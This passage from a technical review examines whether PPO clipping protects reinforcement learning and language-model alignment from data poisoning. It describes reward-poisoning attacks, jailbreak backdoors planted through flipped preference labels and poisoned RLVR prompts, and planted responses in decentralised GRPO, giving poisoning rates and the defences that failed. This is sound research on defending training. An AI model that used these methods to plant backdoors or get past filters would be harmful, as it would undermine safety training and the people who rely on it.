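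Ratio clipping takes effect only after an update has moved the policy. At the next gradient step, uncorrupted samples whose ratios have moved the wrong way still produce gradients that counter the change, provided the server gives those gradients any weight.

In other systems, each participant runs PPO locally and uploads only the resulting change in parameters. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) describes such a design for controlling small electricity networks. It replaces plain averaging of the uploads because a single adversarial participant makes averaging unsafe. Clipping happens on each participant's own computer, where an attacker can skip it, so any protection has to come from the server's rule for combining the uploads.

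### Small corruptions that accumulate

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows why it isn't enough for a server to replace the average gradient with a median or discard gradients that look unusual. Honest gradients are noisy, so an attacker can send a slightly wrong gradient that lies well within the normal spread.

In an example with one parameter, five of 25 workers are malicious. The honest gradients have a standard deviation of σ, and the attackers all send a value one σ below the true mean. About three of the 20 honest values typically lie even lower, so the false values don't stand out, but they shift the median down by about 0.32σ. If the true gradient is positive but smaller than that, the median has the wrong sign. After 100 rounds the shifts add up to 32σ, while the median's random errors partly cancel and add up to only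 about 2.5σ.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which its final error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where δ is the malicious share of the workers and μ measures how sharply the objective curves around its optimum. More rounds don't reduce this error.

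In the first of the remedy's two parts, each worker sends a running average of its gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value each round, the noise in honest workers' gradients shrinks to about 23% of its size, while a constant false shift stays as large as before. The attackers' value is then more than four standard deviations from the mean instead of one.

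The server combines these averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result *v*, shortens each worker's difference from *v* to a maximum length τ, and adds the mean of the shortened differences:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\Big)$$

Five attackers among 25 workers can thus shift the result by at most τ/5 in a round. PPO's ratio clipping has no equivalent, because it uses no information about who supplied a sample or what earlier batches contained.

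Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on image classification with 25 workers, usually five of them malicious. Without momentum, every rule, including centred clipping, lost accuracy under an attack that accumulated over time. Adding momentum brought centred clipping close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The defence assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. If different workers can be malicious each round, the lower bound applies to every method. A later paper, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022), redesigned two known attacks to get around centred clipping by using the momentum that the server broadcasts to all workers.

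Median-like rules can also harm training when nobody is attacking. On a set of handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before, models trained with these rules learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy. The same could happen in reinforcement learning. If one worker in ten finds a rare reward, its gradient looks like an outlier, and a median will discard it.

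### Fault-tolerant policy gradients

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, built FedPG-BR, a filter designed for policy gradients. It assumes that the gradient from any single run of the policy lies within a distance σ of the true gradient, so the gradients from two honest workers are at most 2σ apart. The server finds a gradient that lies close to more than half of the others and discards everything more than 2σ from it. A false gradient that passes this filter can be at most 3σ from the true gradient. The server first tries a tighter filter, which relies on averages over large batches lying closer together.

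The guarantee holds as long as fewer than half the workers are faulty, but it contains an error term that grows with the square of the faulty share. This term shrinks only with larger batches, not with more rounds, which fits the lower bound for rules without memory. Faulty workers also increase the number of runs each worker has to collect. Ignoring the constants in the formula, three faulty workers out of ten nearly double it.

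In the experiments, three of ten workers were faulty. They sent random vectors, acted at random, or sent the negative of their gradient multiplied by 2.5. On the half-cheetah robot, two ordinary methods that averaged all ten gradients did worse than a single honest worker, and neither method learned at all when the faulty workers acted at random. FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest workers. Attackers who knew the filter and aimed for the edge of the 3σ region reduced its performance only slightly.

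That last result depended on the attack. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that maximises the angle, rather than the distance, between the server's combined gradient and the one it would have computed without the attack. The policy then drifts a little further off course each round. Of the five attacks they tested on three simple control tasks, only this one defeated FedPG-BR.

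Fang and colleagues' defence divides the workers into groups, trains one policy per group, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. It doesn't limit how far a malicious worker can move its own group's policy, but the worker can't corrupt the others. If ten policies vote eight to two for an action, two malicious workers can at most reduce that to six to four. They report that the reward under attack stayed close to that of plain averaging with no attackers. However, each policy learns from only a fraction of the data, and the system has to run every policy for each decision, which would take a lot of compute for large language models.

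Both defences also rely on a trusted server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the need for one by combining robust aggregation with a protocol that lets the workers agree on the result among themselves. FedPG-BR's filter relies on gradients with tightly controlled noise. Fan and colleagues leave extending it to other policy optimisation methods, which would include PPO, to future work.

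## Poisoning experiments on control and game-playing policies

An attacker who controls only the rewards can choose which policy earns the most, and a good learning algorithm will then find that policy. Clipping may slow the search, but it doesn't change which policy earns the most. Attacks of this kind have worked on PPO and on algorithms without a clip range.

### Rewards that make a bad policy look best

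Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who sees each state, action and reward and can change the reward, but knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the task works. Their "action evasion" attack picks a random action for every state and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the learner takes an action close to it. In a maze, the penalised direction will by chance be the only way forward at some crossing, so the learner never reaches the exit. Their "action inducing" attack instead penalises every action except those close to the random ones. Once the learner avoids the penalised actions, the attacker has few rewards left to change, so it corrupts few steps.

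The experiments covered PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots, and two versions of deep Q-learning on four simpler tasks. DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse a large store of old data and have no clipping rule. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, training lasted 600,000 steps. A good policy there earns about 4 per step. The attacker could change any single reward by up to 25, and the rewards in one episode by up to 2,500 in total.

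The table gives the return of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs, for different limits on the share of corrupted steps. Without an attack, SAC reached 3,496 and TD3 reached 3,502.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random steps | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
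| TD3, random steps | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Corrupting 2% of the steps at random did little harm, but penalizing particular actions with the same budget left both learners unable to hop. Results between these extremes varied a lot from run to run, which may be why action inducing did less damage at 2% than at 1%. Xu and colleagues report that their two attacks usually worked on the other learners too, including PPO. One exception was a version of deep Q-learning on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

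Clipping could force such an attack to corrupt more steps. A learner that gives up the penalised action slowly keeps triggering penalties, and each penalty uses up some of the attacker's budget. Suppose a policy takes the penalised action half the time and collects 2,048 samples per batch. If each policy update cuts the action's probability by 20%, the attacker corrupts about 5,120 steps in total. If each update halves the probability, the total is about 2,048. A budget of 1% on Hopper is 6,000 steps, which covers either case, so slower learning would stop only an attacker with a smaller budget.

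### Poison that takes the learner's update into account

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) studies a more powerful attacker, which intercepts each batch before the learner trains on it and can change the rewards, states or actions. The attacker can poison only a limited number of policy updates, and the size of the changes within a batch is also limited. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, a typical limit lets the attacker flip 10% of the recorded actions.

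The attack, called VA2C-P, handles each batch in three steps:

1. The attacker trains a critic on the true data, to estimate how good the learner's policy really is.
2. The attacker runs a copy of the learner's update on altered versions of the batch and looks for the alteration that leads to the worst policy.
3. The attacker compares the policies that the clean and the altered batch would produce. If the difference is among the largest so far, the learner gets the altered batch. Otherwise the attacker saves the budget for later.

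Against PPO, the copied update includes the clipping rule, so the attacker in effect searches for poison that works despite clipping.

The learners were a plain policy gradient method, A2C (a policy gradient method with a critic), ACKTR (which adds a trust region) and PPO. They trained on five tasks, from CartPole to the half-cheetah robot, with ten random seeds each. The VA2C-P attack lowered rewards more than random corruption did with the same budget, and choosing when to attack made it more effective in almost every case. Random corruption sometimes improved the learner's results. In other runs, on CartPole and LunarLander, the attack caused policies to learn to move right all the time.

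Comparing these learners can't isolate the effect of clipping, because they differ from PPO in other ways too. The plain policy gradient method has neither PPO's clip range nor its critic. A2C and ACKTR updated after every 80 steps, collected from 16 copies of the task, while PPO updated after each full episode.

Xu and colleagues later compared the two attacks on PPO in Swimmer, a task with a snake-like robot. They trained for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps and averaged the return over all of training and over ten runs. In this version of VA2C-P, the attacker knew the learning algorithm but not the policy's parameters.

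| Attack on PPO | Average return per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, penalising a random policy's actions | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, penalising a mediocre policy's actions | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, penalising an expert policy's actions | −2.16 |

Penalising random actions halved PPO's return, and penalising good actions made the return negative. The attacks in the last two rows require the attacker to already have a decent policy for the task.

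The attacker had a large budget in this comparison. It could change the rewards in a batch by a root mean square of 1, while PPO without an attack earned only about 0.03 per step. This implementation of PPO also learned Swimmer less well than the one in Xu and colleagues' main experiments. Clipping at a fixed ε didn't protect PPO from the attack, but we can't tell from these results whether PPO would have done worse without clipping.

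### How much poison one update can absorb

Sun and colleagues also define a quantity that could measure clipping's contribution. The stability radius of an update is the smallest corruption of the batch that changes the resulting policy by more than δ in some state. If they measure the change by total variation, any smaller corruption lowers the expected reward by at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\delta A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

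where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. (The second term is slightly simplified.) The main text of their paper mentions only the first term, which shrinks with the square of δ and so makes small changes look almost harmless. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the first term is about 0.04 times A_max and the second is 0.2 times A_max. For small changes, the possible loss is therefore roughly proportional to δ, and the losses from many slightly poisoned updates can add up.

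If clipping makes an update harder to poison, PPO should have a larger stability radius with the clip than without it. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the two. They used the idea of a stability radius to choose which updates to attack. The radius also depends on the whole distribution over actions in the worst state, which PPO's ratios don't measure.

### Backdoors in game-playing policies

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a game-playing policy by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the screens in the training data and rewarding a chosen action whenever the pattern appears. *SleeperNets* (2024) studies backdoor attacks on PPO agents in tasks that include car racing, merging onto a highway and trading bitcoin. One set of its experiments varies two of the attack's settings and measures how well the policy still performs its ordinary task. These experiments test how sensitive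 the attack is to those settings, but they don't isolate the effect of clipping.

Games often have only a handful of actions, so an attacker rarely has to wait long for the target action to appear. Suppose a policy has four actions and takes each 25% of the time when the attacker's pattern is present. If the attacker puts the pattern into 0.5% of the samples, a batch of 2,048 contains about ten of them, and two or three of these will include the target action. Even if ideal clipping limited the growth of that action's probability to 20% per policy update, the probability would pass 90% after eight updates, which is less than 2% of a run with 488 updates.

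### What natural policy gradient tolerates

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, study an attacker who corrupts whole episodes. The attacker knows the task and the algorithm, watches all of training, and can replace any reward and any next state. The only limit is that the attacker can corrupt at most a fraction ρ of the episodes.

No algorithm can reliably get closer to the best possible total reward than

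$$\frac{\rho}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

even with unlimited data. The proof constructs two tasks with different best policies and shows that the attacker can make one look like the other. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of episodes corrupted, the unavoidable loss is 0.5, on a scale where the total reward can reach 100.

They then analyse natural policy gradient, the method on which TRPO builds. In their version, the learner fits a linear formula that predicts the total reward after each action. It then multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of the predicted reward times the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, like the average true ones, the loss is at most of the order of

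$$W\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

Here W limits the size of the fitted weights, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and κ measures how badly the starting states cover those that the best policy visits (1 is ideal). The square root arises because bounded false rewards in a share ρ of the data can raise the squared prediction error in proportion to ρ, and the loss depends on the square root of that error.

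The bound is too loose to use as a safety limit. With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% corruption, the square root alone is 141, which is more than the largest possible total reward. But the formula shows how the damage scales. The learning rate doesn't appear in it, so in this analysis smaller steps don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from corruption. The protection comes from the limits on the rewards and on the fitted weights.

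If false rewards have no size limit, a few enormous values can change the fitted formula arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues add a filter and prove that the loss then grows with the fourth root of ρ. At 1% corruption, the fourth root is 0.32 and the square root is 0.1, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for limited rewards, but it covers false rewards of any size. Both guarantees require starting states that already cover the important parts of the task. For a version that explores by itself, the loss grows with the seventh root of ρ and the square of the number of features in the linear formula.

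### Discarding samples and limiting the step

The filter, an existing algorithm called SEVER, looks for samples that pull the fit in an unusual direction. It fits the formula, computes each sample's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients differ the most. It then scores each sample by how far its gradient lies along that direction, drops the samples with the highest scores, and repeats until the spread of the gradients is small enough.

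For robots, Zhang and colleagues built the filter into TRPO. The practical version assumes an upper limit on the corrupted share of samples and removes twice that limit from every batch. With a limit of 1% and batches of 25,000 steps, it removes 500 steps before each policy update. The critic also trains only on the remaining samples.

One experiment compared ordinary and filtered TRPO on six simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most damage. Ordinary TRPO failed completely on all six tasks, and the most damaging factor was 64 each time. Under attack, filtered TRPO did about as well as ordinary TRPO did without one. It also matched ordinary TRPO on clean data, so discarding some uncorrupted samples did little harm to its performance on these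 tasks.

TRPO failed even though its limit on the average KL divergence, 0.01, covers every action in the sampled states, including actions that PPO's clipping doesn't cover. The limit restricts the size of the step but not its direction, which depends on the data. If one episode in a batch of 25 has its rewards reversed and multiplied by 64, it can outweigh the other 24, and TRPO then takes a step of normal size in the wrong direction. If a filter removes that episode, the direction depends only on the other 24.

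The failure at a factor of 64 is also more severe than we would expect from the average reward. If the poisoned episodes are otherwise typical, the average reward falls to 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times its true value, so good behaviour still gets more reward than bad. The false returns probably also distort the critic's value estimates, which then corrupts the advantage estimates in later, clean batches. The average changes sign only above a factor of 99, and in a separate run with a factor of 100, the half-cheetah learned to run backwards.

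These results may not carry over to standard PPO, because reward clipping would remove most of the effect of a factor of 64 before the probability ratio had any effect. On the humanoid robot, TRPO learned about as well as on clean data when the factor was 4 or less, which fits the theory for bounded rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether a similar filter would work for PPO.

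Xu and colleagues argue that reversing rewards is a weak attack, and that a defence tested only against weak attacks can give a false sense of security. In their test, reversing the rewards at 1% of steps lowered TD3's return on Hopper from 3,502 to 3,157 and left SAC's roughly unchanged. But this test doesn't reproduce the attack that broke TRPO, because they reversed the rewards without multiplying them. The small factors in the humanoid experiment had also done little harm.

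The objection to the filter's evidence is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues tested the filter only against reversed rewards. On the humanoid, it caught more of the false data as the factor multiplying those rewards grew. The action evasion attack's penalty on Hopper is 25, about a tenth of a good policy's reward multiplied by 64, so a filter might miss more of that attack's false data. Xu and colleagues didn't test filtered TRPO against their attacks.

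Filtering is also computationally demanding for large networks because it needs a separate gradient for every sample. With 25,000 samples and a network of 10,000 parameters, the gradients form a matrix with 250 million entries. With PPO, a filter might also discard the extreme but unpoisoned samples that Garg and colleagues found.

### A guarantee based on the attacker's aim

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make one particular policy look best by a small margin. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards, but can work out which true rewards would have led such an attacker to produce them. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case performance across those possible true rewards. This defense does not limit the step or discard samples.

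If the assumption holds and the learner knows the margin, the chosen policy does at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The learner can calculate the policy's score under the poisoned rewards, so it has a guaranteed minimum for the true score. In an example with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The method is for small tasks with a known list of states and actions, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes the rewards more than necessary.

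### An experiment that would isolate clipping

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues varied ε or removed the clip when they attacked PPO, and Zhang and colleagues tested only TRPO. A direct test of the clip's effect would train PPO on the same task, under the same attack, with ε set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and with no clip at all. Reward clipping, advantage normalisation and gradient-norm clipping would have to stay the same in every version, because each of them also limits the effect of a false reward.

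A better measure than the final score alone is the number of policy updates each version needs to learn the task from clean data, compared with the number it needs to adopt the attacker's policy from poisoned data. The final score alone would be misleading because a version that learns slowly also adopts the attacker's policy slowly. If lowering ε doubles both numbers, clipping has only slowed training, but it has given real protection if clean learning takes 1.2 times as long and the attack takes three times as long.

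The test should compare the versions both at a shared learning rate and at the best rate for each, because Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO works best at a rate several times lower without clipping. The attacker should also adapt to each version, as VA2C-P does by copying the learner's update. Runs with a single gradient step per batch would provide a check, since clipping has no effect there and the attack should harm all versions equally at the same learning rate. Stopping the attack halfway through some runs would show whether a clipped policy recovers sooner because it has moved less, or later because clipping also slows the updates that undo the damage.

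## Poisoning experiments on language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), poisoned labels reach the policy in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns from these labels to score any response. PPO then has the policy write new responses, and their scores, minus the critic's predictions, become the advantages. Someone who flips labels can teach the reward model to give high scores to harmful responses, but can't write the policy's responses or score them directly. Clipping acts only in the second stage, and it works the same way whether or not the scores are falsely high.

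### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two responses. In a random share of these, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the harmful response counted as the better one. The table shows how often the smaller reward model then gave the harmless response the higher score:

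| Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning the policy took much more poisoned data. After PPO, the trigger made models of both sizes give harmful responses only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Without the trigger, the responses stayed harmless.

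Raising the poisoned share from 0.5% to 5% gives PPO a more consistent false reward and about ten times as many triggered prompts, so the gap between the two shares is weaker evidence that PPO resists poison than it looks. With 0.5% poison, the reward model scores the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, so many of the resulting advantages cancel out. With 5%, it does so in about 72%. PPO reuses the prompts from the comparisons, so one pass through them includes about 210 triggered prompts at 0.5% and 2,130 at 5%.

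With a poisoned share of 3%, the model learned the backdoor when PPO went through the prompts twice instead of once. This backdoor was still weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more triggered prompts (about 2,550). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoned share matters more than the total number of triggered prompts. A share of 3% was also enough when all the poison concerned a single harmful topic, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

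### Longer answers

An attack that doesn't depend on a trigger can affect every prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to favour longer answers, which cost more to generate. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO:

| Labels | Average length in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
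| Clean | 63 | | 7.4% |
| Random pairs flipped | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| Selected pairs flipped | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

In both poisoned versions, the flipped pairs were those in which the rejected answer was longer by the widest margin, after a filter had removed the pairs that mattered most for safety. The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 50% of test pairs, up from 42% with clean labels, yet the policy's answers grew by more than a third. PPO can therefore turn a small bias in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. In a separate experiment, the same method raised the share of answers with exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%.

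Wang, Wu and colleagues found that longer PPO training made the model more vulnerable, as Rando and Tramèr had. Removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss shortened the answers to 77 tokens but raised the share of harmful answers to 12%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the labelled pairs themselves. It has no reward model, no critic and no ratio clipping, and the policy doesn't write any responses during training. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y₊* and rejected response *y₋*, it minimises

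$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and π_ref is a fixed starting model. As in the reference penalty, a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. A pair's pull on the policy fades gradually as the two responses move apart, with no point at which it stops. With β = 0.1, the pull has fallen to a fifth of its initial strength when the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That is less extreme than it sounds, because a factor of about 1.25 per token over 100 tokens is enough to produce it.

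Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned DPO with the same dataset and the same kind of backdoor. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one version of the attack they poisoned random pairs, and in the other they used a cleanly trained copy of the model to choose the pairs. GPT-4 then rated the Llama model's responses to triggered prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful):

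| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With randomly chosen pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues put the poisoning threshold at 4% to 5% for both DPO and PPO. Their abstract compares 0.5% for DPO with 4% or more for PPO, but the DPO figure comes from selected pairs and the PPO figure from random ones. They also found similar results for the two methods with 10% random poison, although a share that large breaks both and so gives little information about the threshold. The 0.5% figure is also favourable to the attacker, since on Mistral and Gemma selected poison needed a share of about 1% to match or approach the effect of 4% random poison.

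They suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against selected poison, because selecting the most harmful pairs had not helped Rando and Tramèr. But the two papers selected pairs by different criteria, and neither tried DPO's criterion on PPO. In *RLHFPoison*, selection clearly helped against PPO, though for a different goal.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter to protect DPO from poisoned data, which look for unusual examples by their loss, gradients or internal features. None reliably separated the poison from the clean data. Removing the examples with the lowest loss worked best, catching about 60% of the selected poison but missing most of the random poison.

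### Whether clipping explains the resistance

DPO has no clip, but it breaks at about the same share of random poison as PPO. If clipping were the main reason PPO resists small amounts of poison, DPO should break at a lower share. The comparison can't rule out a contribution from clipping, since the methods differ in several other ways that could offset its effect, but it provides no evidence of one.

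The ideal-clip arithmetic also shows that the clip range alone would not have kept the backdoor out. Suppose each PPO batch in Rando and Tramèr's setup holds 128 prompts, so that one pass through the dataset takes about 330 policy updates. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, about half the batches contain no triggered prompt, but more than 150 contain at least one. Under an ideal clip, raising a probability from one in a million to one half takes 72 such updates.

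Fresh sampling is a more likely explanation. In DPO, every poisoned pair contains the harmful text, and the loss raises that text's probability even if the policy would not have written it. In PPO, the policy has to write a harmful response before the reward model can reward it. A safety-trained policy may rarely do so, and at a 0.5% poisoning rate it gets only a couple of hundred opportunities.

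The reference penalty could matter too. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, lowering β made DPO more vulnerable to poisoning. Rando and Tramèr used such a penalty with PPO and tuned its strength to stop the model from producing garbled text, but they didn't test how it affected the attack. They explain RLHF's resistance to poisoning by noting that annotators often disagree, so RLHF already has to cope with noisy labels. That explanation would apply to the reward model, which is trained before clipping is used.

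Training length is the hardest factor to separate from clipping. If clipping slows changes to the policy, a longer run should allow it to learn the backdoor, as happened at a 3% poisoning rate. But a low learning rate or a shortage of harmful samples would produce the same result, and none of these experiments varied ε to isolate the effect of clipping.

### Planted responses in decentralised GRPO

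Attackers who can supply responses don't have to wait for the policy to write them. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, four participants trained copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and shared their responses, and one of the four was malicious. Each policy update used 32 prompts with twelve responses each. The attacker submitted responses with correct final answers but unwanted content in the working. They ran each attack five times:

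| Unwanted behaviour | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of responses after about 40 updates |
| A false sum in the working | About 90% |
| A call to an outside code library | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | More than double the length |

The attack was also fast on a model twice the size, which passed 50% for some behaviours after 20 updates. Most attacks took longer to succeed, though. Withholding the correct answers from the participants didn't help, because the attacker could usually work them out.

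The attack weakens as the honest models improve. Suppose three of twelve responses are poisoned and each gets a reward of 1. If every honest response is wrong, each poisoned one has an advantage of 1.73. If four of the nine honest responses are right, the advantage falls to 0.85, and if all nine are right, it falls to zero. An attacker therefore has the most influence early in training or on hard problems.

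The attack failed at very small malicious shares when every participant contributed some responses to each prompt. But a smaller share made little difference when each participant supplied all the responses to its own prompts, because the attacker still controlled whole groups of responses and so determined their advantages.

The experiments took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect, but a rough comparison suggests that even an ideal clip would have delayed the attack by a few dozen updates at most. Under an ideal clip, the probability of a five-token phrase can rise from one in a million to one half in 15 to 72 updates, depending on how its improbability is spread over the tokens. In the experiments, the phrase appeared in over 60% of responses within 20 updates. The comparison is rough because the phrase's actual starting probability is unknown.

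The learning rate may matter more for speed. Blagoev and colleagues used 0.00002, which is 20 times the typical rate for language models.

They also tried a reference penalty with β set to 0.01 and 0.1. It gave minimal protection and slowed learning when there was no attack. The attacker put copies of the phrase into every batch, so the formula for the best policy under a reference penalty, which assumes that all samples come from the policy, does not apply. Under that formula, a β of 0.1 would make it hard to turn a very rare response into a common one.

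### Defences for shared responses

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the one that needs less computation, each honest participant runs incoming responses through its own copy of the model and rejects any response containing a token outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. Because this defence checks each token separately, it can catch a short planted phrase that would barely change an average over the whole response.

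This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library but not the false sum, probably because a wrong digit is often among the 50 most likely tokens. It also couldn't stop the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the trained model. The check only works if all participants have the same model. If they also shared their random seeds and could reproduce one another's calculations exactly, they could verify that a response came from the model, which would also catch a planted digit.

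The other defence asks a separate language model to judge each response and sets the reward to zero if it finds anything wrong or irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues compared several judges on poisoned responses and on correct solutions from the dataset:

| Judge | Accepted with planted phrase | Accepted with false sum | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 38% | 7.4% | 83% |
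| 14 billion | 3.75% | 1.5% | 75% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 86% | 19% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 1.2% | 96% |

Every judge except the one marked "verdict only" wrote out its criticisms before giving a verdict. The 14-billion-parameter judge was best at catching the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The larger judge often did not flag the phrase, possibly because it focused on the mathematics.

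In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge completely stopped the phrase and the code library. The false sum spread until about update 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Long answers still got past the judge because they contained no errors. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task.

The defence failed when the model being trained also served as the judge. The model received rewards for solving problems but none for rejecting poisoned responses, and it ended up accepting everything. None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the defence, and such an attacker might write responses that mislead the judge.

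### Poisoned prompts and an honest checker

Poisoned prompts can corrupt training even when the policy writes every response and the checker works correctly. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoors in RLVR*, using GRPO on mathematics, science and coding problems. They added 200 poisoned prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples, about 2% of the data. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request and a trigger, so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. The checker only compared the final answer with the correct one, so it rewarded the harmful responses.

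The table shows how often the trigger led to a harmful response, and the accuracy on mathematics after training on the mathematics problems:

| Model | Harmful before training | Harmful, clean training | Harmful, poisoned training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
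| Qwen2.5, 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

The Mistral and Llama results are better evidence than the Qwen2.5 results that the poison left ordinary learning intact, because some Qwen2.5 models improve even with random rewards. Without the trigger, safety scores were also within 0.6 points of those from clean training.

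The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 200 poisoned prompts, the attack worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes. Rando and Tramèr found instead that the share matters more. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues' false reward comes straight from the checker, so its strength doesn't depend on how much poisoned data a reward model was trained on.

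These runs used the standard clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. If each batch held 256 prompts, five passes through the mathematics data took about 160 policy updates. The harmful responses already occurred in 9% to 25% of cases, so even if clipping had worked perfectly, they would have needed only 6 to 12 updates to reach their final rates. If training took only one gradient step per batch, clipping had no effect. In either case, the clip range offered little protection because the harmful behaviour was already common enough for GRPO to sample and reward.

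A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every response fails, and another test confirms how much this matters. The researchers had used other models to choose the poisoned prompts, keeping those on which the models sometimes gave a harmful response and still solved the problem. When they skipped this check, the backdoor's success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%.

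Guo and colleagues also compared three ways of planting a backdoor. Supervised training, which shows the model the harmful responses directly, needed only about 50 examples to match what GRPO did with 200. Training with a poisoned reward model was the least effective. But the GRPO backdoor generalized much better to other kinds of harmful task. On those tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied in 82% of cases after GRPO, compared with 39% after supervised training on 200 examples. The GRPO backdoor was also harder to remove. Two backdoor defences cut the supervised backdoor's success rate from 79% to between 24% and 29%, but cut the GRPO backdoor's only from 69% to between 57% and 61%.

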